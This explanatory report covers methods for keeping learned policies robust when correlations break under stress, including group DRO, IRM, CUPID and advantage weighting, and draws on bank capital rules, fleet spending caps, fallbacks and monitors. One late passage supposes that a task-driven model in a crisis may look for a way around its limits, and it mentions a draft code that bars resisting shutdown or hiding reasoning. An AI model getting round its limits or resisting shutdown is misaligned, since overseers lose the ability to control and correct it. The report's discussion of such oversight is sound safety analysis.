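The fitted tail cut the average loss by more than 40% on the extreme paths, those where the contract's payout is in the top 0.1%, without changing the ordinary average. Both policies used CVaR, so the comparison doesn't show what is lost by using CVaR instead of ordinary training. In a separate experiment, the two methods ended with about the same CVaR on new data, so the improvement on the extreme paths doesn't mean that overall tail risk fell by as much.

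### Choosing the set of possible worlds

Group DRO and CVaR are both special cases of distributional robustness, which minimises

max over Q in 𝒬 of E[loss(θ)], with cases drawn from Q

Here 𝒬 is a set of distributions the policy might meet. For group DRO, it contains every mixture of the listed groups. For CVaR, it contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as in training.

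The designer uses knowledge of stress to choose the set 𝒬. In the worked example, if 𝒬 includes stress shares of up to 5%, the trained policy still relies on the cue, because the cue is more accurate until the share reaches about 6.7%. If 𝒬 includes shares of up to 10%, the policy relies on the sound feature instead. A much larger set could include worlds in which the sound feature fails too, and the safest policy might then be to ignore both and guess. Sagawa and colleagues used groups partly to avoid such pessimism about implausible worlds.

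### Relations that hold in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for relations that stay the same across several training environments, such as different hospitals or years. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives the objective, which Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed in 2019:

minimise Σ L_e(w∘φ), such that w is the best predictor from φ in every environment e

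where φ extracts features from the input, w makes a prediction from them, and L_e is the average loss in environment e.

In the made-up hospital described earlier, 30% of feverish patients had bacterial sepsis before covid and 13% during it. The best prediction from fever alone differs between the two periods, so IRM rules out predicting from fever alone. The model would have to use something whose relationship to sepsis had stayed the same, perhaps a blood test. That protects the model the next time the relationship between fever and sepsis changes, but it gives up information that was useful in both periods.

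But if all the records came from before covid, fever would look invariant and IRM would keep it. The method can reject a cue only if the cue's reliability varies in the training data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) adds that the guarantee for the usual practical version requires more training environments than spurious features, and that small samples make false invariance more likely. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a model can nearly satisfy the practical version, behave correctly on nearly all the training data, and still act like an ordinary model on inputs far from that data, which may be the inputs it meets in a crisis.

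*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of tasks that train a model on some kinds of image and test it on another. It compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM, under identical conditions, and none did better overall than ordinary training. On six of the datasets, average accuracy was 70.9% for ordinary training, 70.6% for IRM and 70.1% for group DRO, according to *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). *ERM++* (2023) then beat the best specialised methods on DomainBed by tuning ordinary training more carefully.

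In current results, some newer methods outperform ordinary training, but IRM does not. On PACS, a DomainBed task with paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method. Several of the leading methods also change the network's design, so their training objectives may not account for all of the improvement.

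### The replies

Some researchers criticize the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks don't include a shift that makes the cue harmful, so relying on it doesn't lower a model's score. They suggest building tests from natural disruptions such as a pandemic. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, find that averaging over varied test cases can hide groups of cases in which the cue is harmful. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that the usual tasks may also be too easy for large models, which may have been trained on similar images.

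Others blame IRM's objective. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a revised one and tests it on artificial problems. These are the losses on a version of ColoredMNIST, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading cue:

| Method | Loss in training | Loss when the cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IRM, basic solver | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IRM, better solver | 0.17 | 0.47 |
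| Revised objective, better solver | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Ideal model | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A model that always assigns equal probability to two possible answers has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With the basic solver, IRM apparently avoided the cue by learning nothing. The revised objective came close to the ideal but almost doubled the ordinary loss in training.

These replies show that the DomainBed averages can't settle whether a method reduces dependence on a cue, but they don't establish that IRM reduces it reliably. In Gourabathina and colleagues' comparison, IRM with race labels raised worst-group accuracy on the chest X-rays from 41.7% to 71.4%. On the heart registry, where IRM had no group labels in training, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.1% to 44.8% in one setting.

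Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which is hard to do for an unprecedented crisis.

### Removing misleading demonstrations

Developers can also leave the objective alone and change the data. *CUPID* does this for robots that learn from demonstrations. The researchers first train a policy on all the demonstrations and record some of its successes and failures. They then estimate how giving a demonstration more weight would change the policy's success:

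influence of a demonstration = average over runs of R × (its effect on the actions in that run)

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the effect is positive if the demonstration made those actions more likely. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low score, and the researchers remove the lowest-scoring ones.

In the bookshelf task described earlier, *CUPID* filtered out many of the demonstrations that paired a white background with a horizontal pull. Removing them raised the robot's success rate from 44% to 84% (11 to 21 of 25 attempts). Nobody had to identify the background as the problem. A rival filter that favoured consistent demonstrations made little difference, because the horizontal pulls were more consistent.

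But the method needs examples of the policy failing. In another task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, and most demonstrations did this by sliding the bin. The researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked, and the original policy failed every time. After they used those failures to filter the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts. If they had tested only ordinary bins, sliding would still have looked like a good technique.

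The effect on performance in ordinary conditions is less clear. The bookshelf tests all used the white background, so they don't show whether the robot got worse against the other one. Estimating the influences takes about as much computation as training the policy. In one simulated task, removing almost any of the demonstrations made the policy worse.

### Giving unusual situations more weight

*Breaking Habits* found that a common part of reinforcement learning can counteract the misleading correlations that an agent's own routine creates. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and let V be the average it expects given the features it pays attention to. Many algorithms train on the advantage,

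A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V

mainly because it makes learning less noisy. The paper proves that the advantage also equals

(1 − P) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

where P is how often this situation and action occur among all those that look the same to the agent. The advantage therefore shrinks for routine cases and stays large for unusual ones.

In one example, a corridor has a key near the start and a door at the end, and opening the door earns a reward only if the agent has the key. If the agent always collects the key first, it can ignore whether it has the key and just walk to the door. When the agent is next to the door and moves towards it, Q is 1 with the key and 0 without it, however often each case occurs. If the agent chooses the best action half the time, the advantages of that move are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. At 90% of the time, they are 0.006 and −0.994,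 so the agent learns almost nothing more from routine success.

In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages and agents trained on Q both did well in the original task, but only those trained on advantages also did well when something forced them off their usual path. Training on advantages therefore didn't visibly hurt performance in ordinary conditions. But many implementations rescale the advantages in each batch of data, and this removed the benefit. The rescaling may explain why agents trained with PPO, which usually includes it, had formed habits in the earlier icy maze experiments.

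The paper's claims don't extend to more complex tasks. Giving a situation a large weight also helps only if that situation occurs. For example, when the agent in the corridor chooses the best action 90% of the time, it reaches the door without the key less than once in 1,000 visits.

### When stress examples are scarce

Most of these methods need some data from the conditions in which the policy fails. Group DRO needs labelled examples, IRM needs environments in which the cue's reliability differs, and *CUPID* needs failed runs. CVaR and the advantage can give rare cases more weight, but only if those cases occur in training.

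Automatic labels for spurious cues are a risky substitute for true ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a dataset on which some corrected models did worse than the uncorrected one. Choosing the model with the best validation score still worked when the true cue labels were available, but it was about as good as picking one at random when the labels came from a tool that looks for cues automatically.

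Even accurate labels cover only cues that somebody has identified. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) warns that a model can come to rely on other cues while developers remove the ones they know about.

Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, uses the model's mistakes in place of group labels. It finds held-out examples for which an already trained model gave the right answer a low probability, then learns a small correction focused on what those examples have in common. On the hair-colour task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 82.8% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell by nine points. MARLA needs less knowledge than group DRO, but the held-out data must still contain the relevant failures, and it won't contain those caused by a future epidemic.

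### Synthetic crises

Developers can instead simulate the missing examples. Each of Pérez Mendoza and Godin's simulated price paths lasts a quarter of a year, so the 400,000 paths in their largest training set amount to 100,000 years of trading. Jumps occur about once every ten years in the simulation, which gives the policy about 10,000 to learn from, compared with about ten in a century of real data at the same rate.

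But all 10,000 jumps follow the same formula, and only about one in 44 is downward. A trader who holds shares to cover a possible payout loses money on them in a crash, and this policy was trained on comparatively few crashes. The researchers tested it in the same simulated market, so its good results on extreme paths don't show how it would perform in a crisis that works differently. A fitted tail doesn't solve this, because it extrapolates from the sizes of losses the simulator already produces.

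More synthetic data can increase a policy's dependence on a correlation that fails under stress. A simulator fitted to markets from 2000 to 2019 would tend to produce stock crashes in which government bonds rise. A policy trained on more of these crashes would rely more on bonds to offset stock losses, and could lose more when stocks and bonds fell together.

Synthetic data is more dependable when the aim is to break a known correlation. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the agent's habit of running to the end. The designers only had to know that the coin's position was a cue; they didn't have to predict any particular emergency. The same approach works for a robot's background or camera position, but not for a cue nobody has noticed.

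Designers can test whether a policy has learned only the crises they imagined by leaving one kind out of training. For instance, they might train a trading policy on synthetic crashes and trading halts, then test it on a synthetic inflation shock. The policy may well fail, since the earlier weather model improved on unseen storms only when it had trained on others that worked the same way.

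## What limits outside the model help when correlations cannot be trusted?

Retraining protects a policy only against failures that appear in its data or that its developers have thought of. A limit outside the model can also reduce the harm from other failures, because it works the same way whatever caused the mistake. Bank regulators have long used such limits. They require banks to hold capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have rewritten the calculation of required capital to allow for correlations that change under stress.

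### From value at risk to expected shortfall

Before 2008, the capital a bank had to hold against its trading depended on value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed. A 99% VaR of $10 million over ten days means a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million. Banks estimated VaR from recent prices, so it was low after a long calm period. According to *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, banks held too little capital against their trading before the crisis.

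Regulators first added a second figure, stressed VaR, which a bank calculated for its current portfolio using price changes from a year of market turmoil. For example, a bank might hold $100 million of shares that typically move by 1% a day now but moved by 2.5% a day in the turmoil. If returns are normally distributed, the ten-day VaR is about $7.4 million and the stressed VaR about $18.4 million. The bank needed capital for both.

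Later rules replaced the two figures with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, calculated from a 250-day period of severe stress. Some developers use the same measure, under the name CVaR, in training. For normally distributed losses, the change of measure makes almost no difference. Expected shortfall is 2.338 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.326, according to AnalystPrep's study notes, *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*. Even for a heavy-tailed t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is only about 7% higher than the 99% VaR.

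The difference between VaR and expected shortfall is much larger when a trader makes the big loss just rare enough for VaR to miss. Suppose a trade loses $100 million with a probability of 0.9% and otherwise earns a small fee. Its 99% VaR shows no loss. Its expected shortfall, the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, is about 0.9/2.5 of $100 million, or $36 million. Daníelsson (2001) warned in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that traders could easily manipulate VaR with trades of this kind.

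### Three sets of correlations

Many banks don't use their own models for this calculation, and those that do must also run a standard one. The standard formula comes from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes minimum rules for banks. Each position gets a weight W, which is its sensitivity to some price multiplied by a prescribed shock to that price. Within a group of similar positions, the rules published by the BIS, the institution that hosts the committee, combine the weights as

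K = √max(0, Σ W(k)² + Σ ρ(k,l) W(k) W(l))

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different positions and ρ is a prescribed correlation. The bank does the whole calculation three times:

high: the smaller of 1.25ρ and 1

medium: ρ

low: the larger of 2ρ − 1 and 0.75ρ

It then keeps the largest of the three totals. The August 2026 copy of the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* still contains the same method.

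Suppose two positions have weights of $100 million each in absolute value and a prescribed correlation of 0.6. In one portfolio, the bank owns both. In the other, it owns the first and has shorted the second as a hedge, so the second weight is negative.

| Correlation used | Bank owns both | Second position is a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | $170 million | $105 million |
| Medium (0.60) | $179 million | $89 million |
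| High (0.75) | $187 million | $71 million |

The high correlation sets the requirement for the first portfolio, and the low correlation sets it for the second. Nobody has to predict which way correlations will move, because each requirement is based on whichever correlation is worse for that portfolio.

The changes are modest, though. In 1998 the average correlation between yield spreads rose from 0.11 to 0.37, but multiplying 0.11 by 1.25 gives only 0.14. A prescribed correlation of zero stays at zero in all three calculations.

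Under the rules, all the correlations also rise or fall together. Suppose a bank holds the first portfolio in shares and the second in commodities. The rules add up the figures for different classes of risk, so the total is $275 million with low correlations, $268 million with medium ones and $258 million with high ones. But if correlations rose among the shares and fell among the commodities, the bank would need $292 million.

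Multiplying every correlation can produce a set that can't all hold at once. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.8 with both B and C, and B and C have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The high scenario turns these into 1, 1 and 0.375, which no three assets can have. The formula can then give a negative variance, which it replaces with zero, so a sensible requirement has to come from the other two scenarios.

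Simple addition across classes is harsher and arguably more useful. Interest rates and shares are separate classes, so the standard formula gives a bank no reduction for holding government bonds as a hedge for its shares. Regulators had never given credit for this hedge, so they didn't have to foresee that it would weaken after 2019.

### Calibrating to the last crisis

In the slides for *The Illusion of Control* (2023), Daníelsson recalls that in 2003 all the usual measures, including expected shortfall, indicated low risk while banks were making the decisions that led to the 2008 crisis. Calibrating a measure to a period of stress partly addresses this problem, because the measure then stays high in calm years. But the period has to come from the past, and a model fitted only to 2008 would still treat government bonds as protection against a fall in shares.

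Adrian and colleagues want regulators' stress tests to include scenarios in which correlations break down, because models fitted to past correlations may understate the new risks. These scenarios rely less on history, though someone still has to choose the correlations.

### When every bank follows the same limit

Daníelsson's main objection is that risk limits change the risk they are supposed to measure, because people trade in response to risk forecasts. In the Russian crisis of 1998, he writes, the volatility of some assets went from 16 to 40 and pushed many banks over their limits at once.

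Suppose a VaR limit lets a bank hold $100 million of an asset when its volatility is 16. VaR is proportional to volatility, so if volatility rises to 40, the same limit allows only $40 million and the bank must sell $60 million. Other banks at their limits have to sell the same proportion at the same time, which pushes prices down and volatility up.

He concludes, as a corollary to Goodhart's law, that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". His evidence doesn't establish anything so general. He tested common models on about 2,500 daily forecasts for each asset. A 99% VaR should be exceeded on about 25 of those days, but one popular model's VaR was exceeded on between about 9 and 55, depending on the asset and the settings. *Blame the models* (Daníelsson, 2008) also found that common models give very inconsistent forecasts in what may be the easiest case. These results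 show that the models were poor, but they don't show that regulatory use was the cause.

He also concedes that most banks would sensibly cut risk after such a shock without being told to, and that regulation played no direct part in 1987. So the dispute is about how much the rules add to selling that would happen anyway. Daníelsson cites theoretical work in which unregulated funds are essential for preventing a crisis because they aren't bound by the same limits. But LTCM, the best-known hedge fund of 1998, needed a rescue itself.

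The newer rules weaken his objection somewhat. If the capital requirement depends on a fixed period of stress, a jump in today's volatility from 16 to 40 doesn't by itself raise it. But losses still reduce a bank's capital and can force it to sell. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes how the EU, the UK and the US have adopted the Basel rules differently. These differences might also make banks' reactions less uniform, though banks under different rules can still hold the same assets.

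In a comment quoted by the economics site VoxEU, the risk manager Jan-Peter Onstwedder accepts that any model based on the past has shortcomings. But he says he still needs a practical way to set and enforce limits, and he asks critics to offer an alternative. In 2001, Daníelsson had suggested that capital levels vary with conditions and that institutions arrange to insure one another.

### Caps on what a system may do

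The nearest equivalent of capital for an AI system is a cap on what it may do or spend without approval, although capital pays for a loss after it happens, while a cap limits how large the loss can get. Banks also use caps. The BIS rules require each trading desk to have defined limits, which can be as simple as a maximum total position, and the bank must prepare daily reports of any breaches and its response.

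A cap on each system separately isn't enough if many systems use the same model. A company might have 1,000 purchasing agents, each of which can spend up to $5,000 a day without approval and has a 1% chance each day of a fault that makes it spend the full $5,000 on useless goods. If the faults are independent, about ten agents fail a day, at a cost of about $50,000, and 30 failures in a day would be extremely unlikely. If the faults instead come from one misleading cue that affects all the agents at once, the average cost is the same, but the company loses nothing on 99 days out of 100 and $5 million on the other.

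A second cap, on the whole fleet's spending, deals with this. The fleet normally spends $500,000 a day, so a daily limit of $1 million would rarely interfere, and it would cut the worst loss by at least four-fifths. The company wouldn't have to know how correlated the agents' faults are or what might cause the agents to fail together.

Caps work best for countable things. A spending limit doesn't prevent a car from blocking an ambulance. If a system splits a large transaction into small ones, each may fall under the per-transaction limit, so the daily total matters too.

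### Stopping, and falling back on something simpler

A trading halt is like a stop button for an AI system. Stopping has drawbacks, as it did for the futures market in 1987, and it is safe only when doing nothing is safe. That is usually true for a purchasing agent, which can wait until morning, but not for a car in the middle of a dark junction.

The alternative is to switch to a simpler policy that depends on fewer correlations. Bank regulation has a version of this. Under the BIS rules, a bank needs its supervisor's approval to use its own model on a trading desk, and the desk must pass tests every quarter. If the model fails, the desk goes back to the standard formula. Individual risk factors that fail an eligibility test need a separate stressed calculation, even if the rest of the desk can use the model.

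A hospital could similarly use a sepsis model only for groups of patients on whom it has recently performed well, and use a plain checklist for everyone else. The checklist would be less accurate on ordinary days, but staff would know what it relied on. However, it must not rely on the same correlations as the model. If both treat fever as a sign of bacterial infection, switching between them achieves little during a viral outbreak.

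Fallback policies can also synchronise agents' trades. If every trading agent responds to unusual conditions by selling, the safeguard may cause the crash it was meant to limit. In Kohli's simulations, giving clients different rule settings was the most effective single remedy for such selling.

### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

A fallback policy needs a trigger, which can come from monitoring the learned policy's behavior. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines two such monitors. One detects inconsistency between the actions a policy plans from one moment to the next, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Neither needs examples of failure, which is a big advantage when the failures of interest haven't happened yet.

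The two monitors catch different faults. A consistency monitor can easily catch a robot that keeps changing its plan, but it may miss one that consistently follows a misleading cue, like the CoinRun agent running to the end of the level. A progress monitor could catch this second fault, but only if it measures progress on the intended task and doesn't rely on the same cue.

Another approach is to classify conditions as calm or stressed. Suppose a detector were as accurate as Poudel's classifier for crisis days, misclassifying 3.5% of stress cases and 3.5% of calm ones, and that stress made up 1% of cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it would correctly flag about 97 of the 100 stress cases but wrongly flag about 347 calm ones, so nearly four in five alarms would be false.

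False alarms matter less if an alarm only triggers a decent fallback. These are the expected costs per decision in the earlier worked example, with an error under stress costing 100 times as much as a calm one, if the detector chooses between the cue and the sound feature:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always the cue | 0.85 |
| Always the sound feature | 0.20 |
| Switch, with a detector that is 96.5% accurate | 0.18 |
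| Switch, with a perfect detector | 0.15 |

Even a detector this good barely improves on using the sound feature all the time. If it missed more than about 7% of stress cases, switching would be worse. So a designer who has a sound but slightly less accurate policy may do better to use it all the time than to rely on a detector, at least when errors under stress are this serious.

Detectors also have a more basic weakness. They usually flag inputs that differ from the training data, but a relation can change while the inputs look ordinary. A COVID patient's temperature looked like any other fever, so the number of alerts at the Michigan hospital would have been a better warning sign than any single patient's data. Many unusual inputs are also harmless, and a detector that flags all of them will soon annoy many users with false alarms.

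### Handing the decision to someone else

A system can also abstain, which means declining to act or passing the case to a person. If p is the chance that the system is wrong, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a human review, it should abstain whenever

p × C > c

If an error counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 10, the system should hand over any case in which it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But it has to estimate that chance, usually from its training data. Because the estimate depends on the same correlation as the decisions, the policy that relies on the cue would still put its chance of error at about 5% under stress, when the true figure is 80%, and would carry on without a review.

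A separate detector can help, but it can flag more cases than people can handle. With the error rates above, people would review 3.5% of cases in calm conditions and 96.5% once stress began, or about 28 times as many. Waymo's queue for remote operators grew similarly. Anyone who relies on human review in an emergency therefore needs either enough staff to handle the increase or a fallback that works when nobody answers.

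Under Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, a model should fail a task rather than break a rule. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Putting rules ahead of finishing tasks would be valuable in a crisis, when the usual way to finish a task may be blocked and a model trained to finish tasks is most likely to look for a way around its limits.

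A rule that a model learns in training isn't really a limit outside the model. Like any other learned behaviour, it might hold in situations similar to those used to teach it and fail in others. A payment system that rejects orders above a spending cap works whether or not the model has learned to respect the cap. Failing a task can also do harm when the task is to watch over a patient. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends its draft code of conduct to guide models from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

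### Where the comparison with banks is weak

A bank can check its risk model every trading day because markets supply prices. In a year of 250 trading days, its losses should exceed a 99% VaR two or three times, and ten times would be a clear warning. Many AI systems never get such feedback, and the hospitals using Epic's model got none about the sepsis cases it missed. Finance also has decades of prices, though they include few extremes. A developer who replaces an AI model, by contrast, must collect much of the evidence again.

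AI inputs also have far more dimensions than the banks' risk models. The Basel rules list ten maturities for each currency's interest rates, which makes 45 pairs, and regulators can prescribe a correlation for each. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, which makes more than 11 billion pairs. A table of those correlations would be little use, because the cues that matter are patterns, such as a white background, and nobody has a complete list of them. This is a good reason to copy the banks' simple caps rather than their correlation formulas.

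Money is also unusually easy to add up and replace. A bank can cover a $10 million loss from its capital, but a financial reserve can't undo an injury. For physical harm, limits on speed or on where a machine may operate are more suitable than a fund to pay for accidents.

Daníelsson's argument applies only to systems that change the conditions they respond to, such as trading agents and navigation apps. A common limit could make them all react at once. The argument doesn't apply to robots that pull books from a shelf, because they don't change how books behave, however many robots there are.

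Developers have an advantage over bank regulators because they can rerun a policy under conditions they choose. Regulators can't replay 1998 without VaR limits to find out how much selling the limits caused. In simulation, a developer can put 1,000 copies of an agent through the same emergency with identical limits, varied limits and no limits, and compare the damage. The results are only as reliable as the simulation, which may leave out how people and other companies' systems would react.
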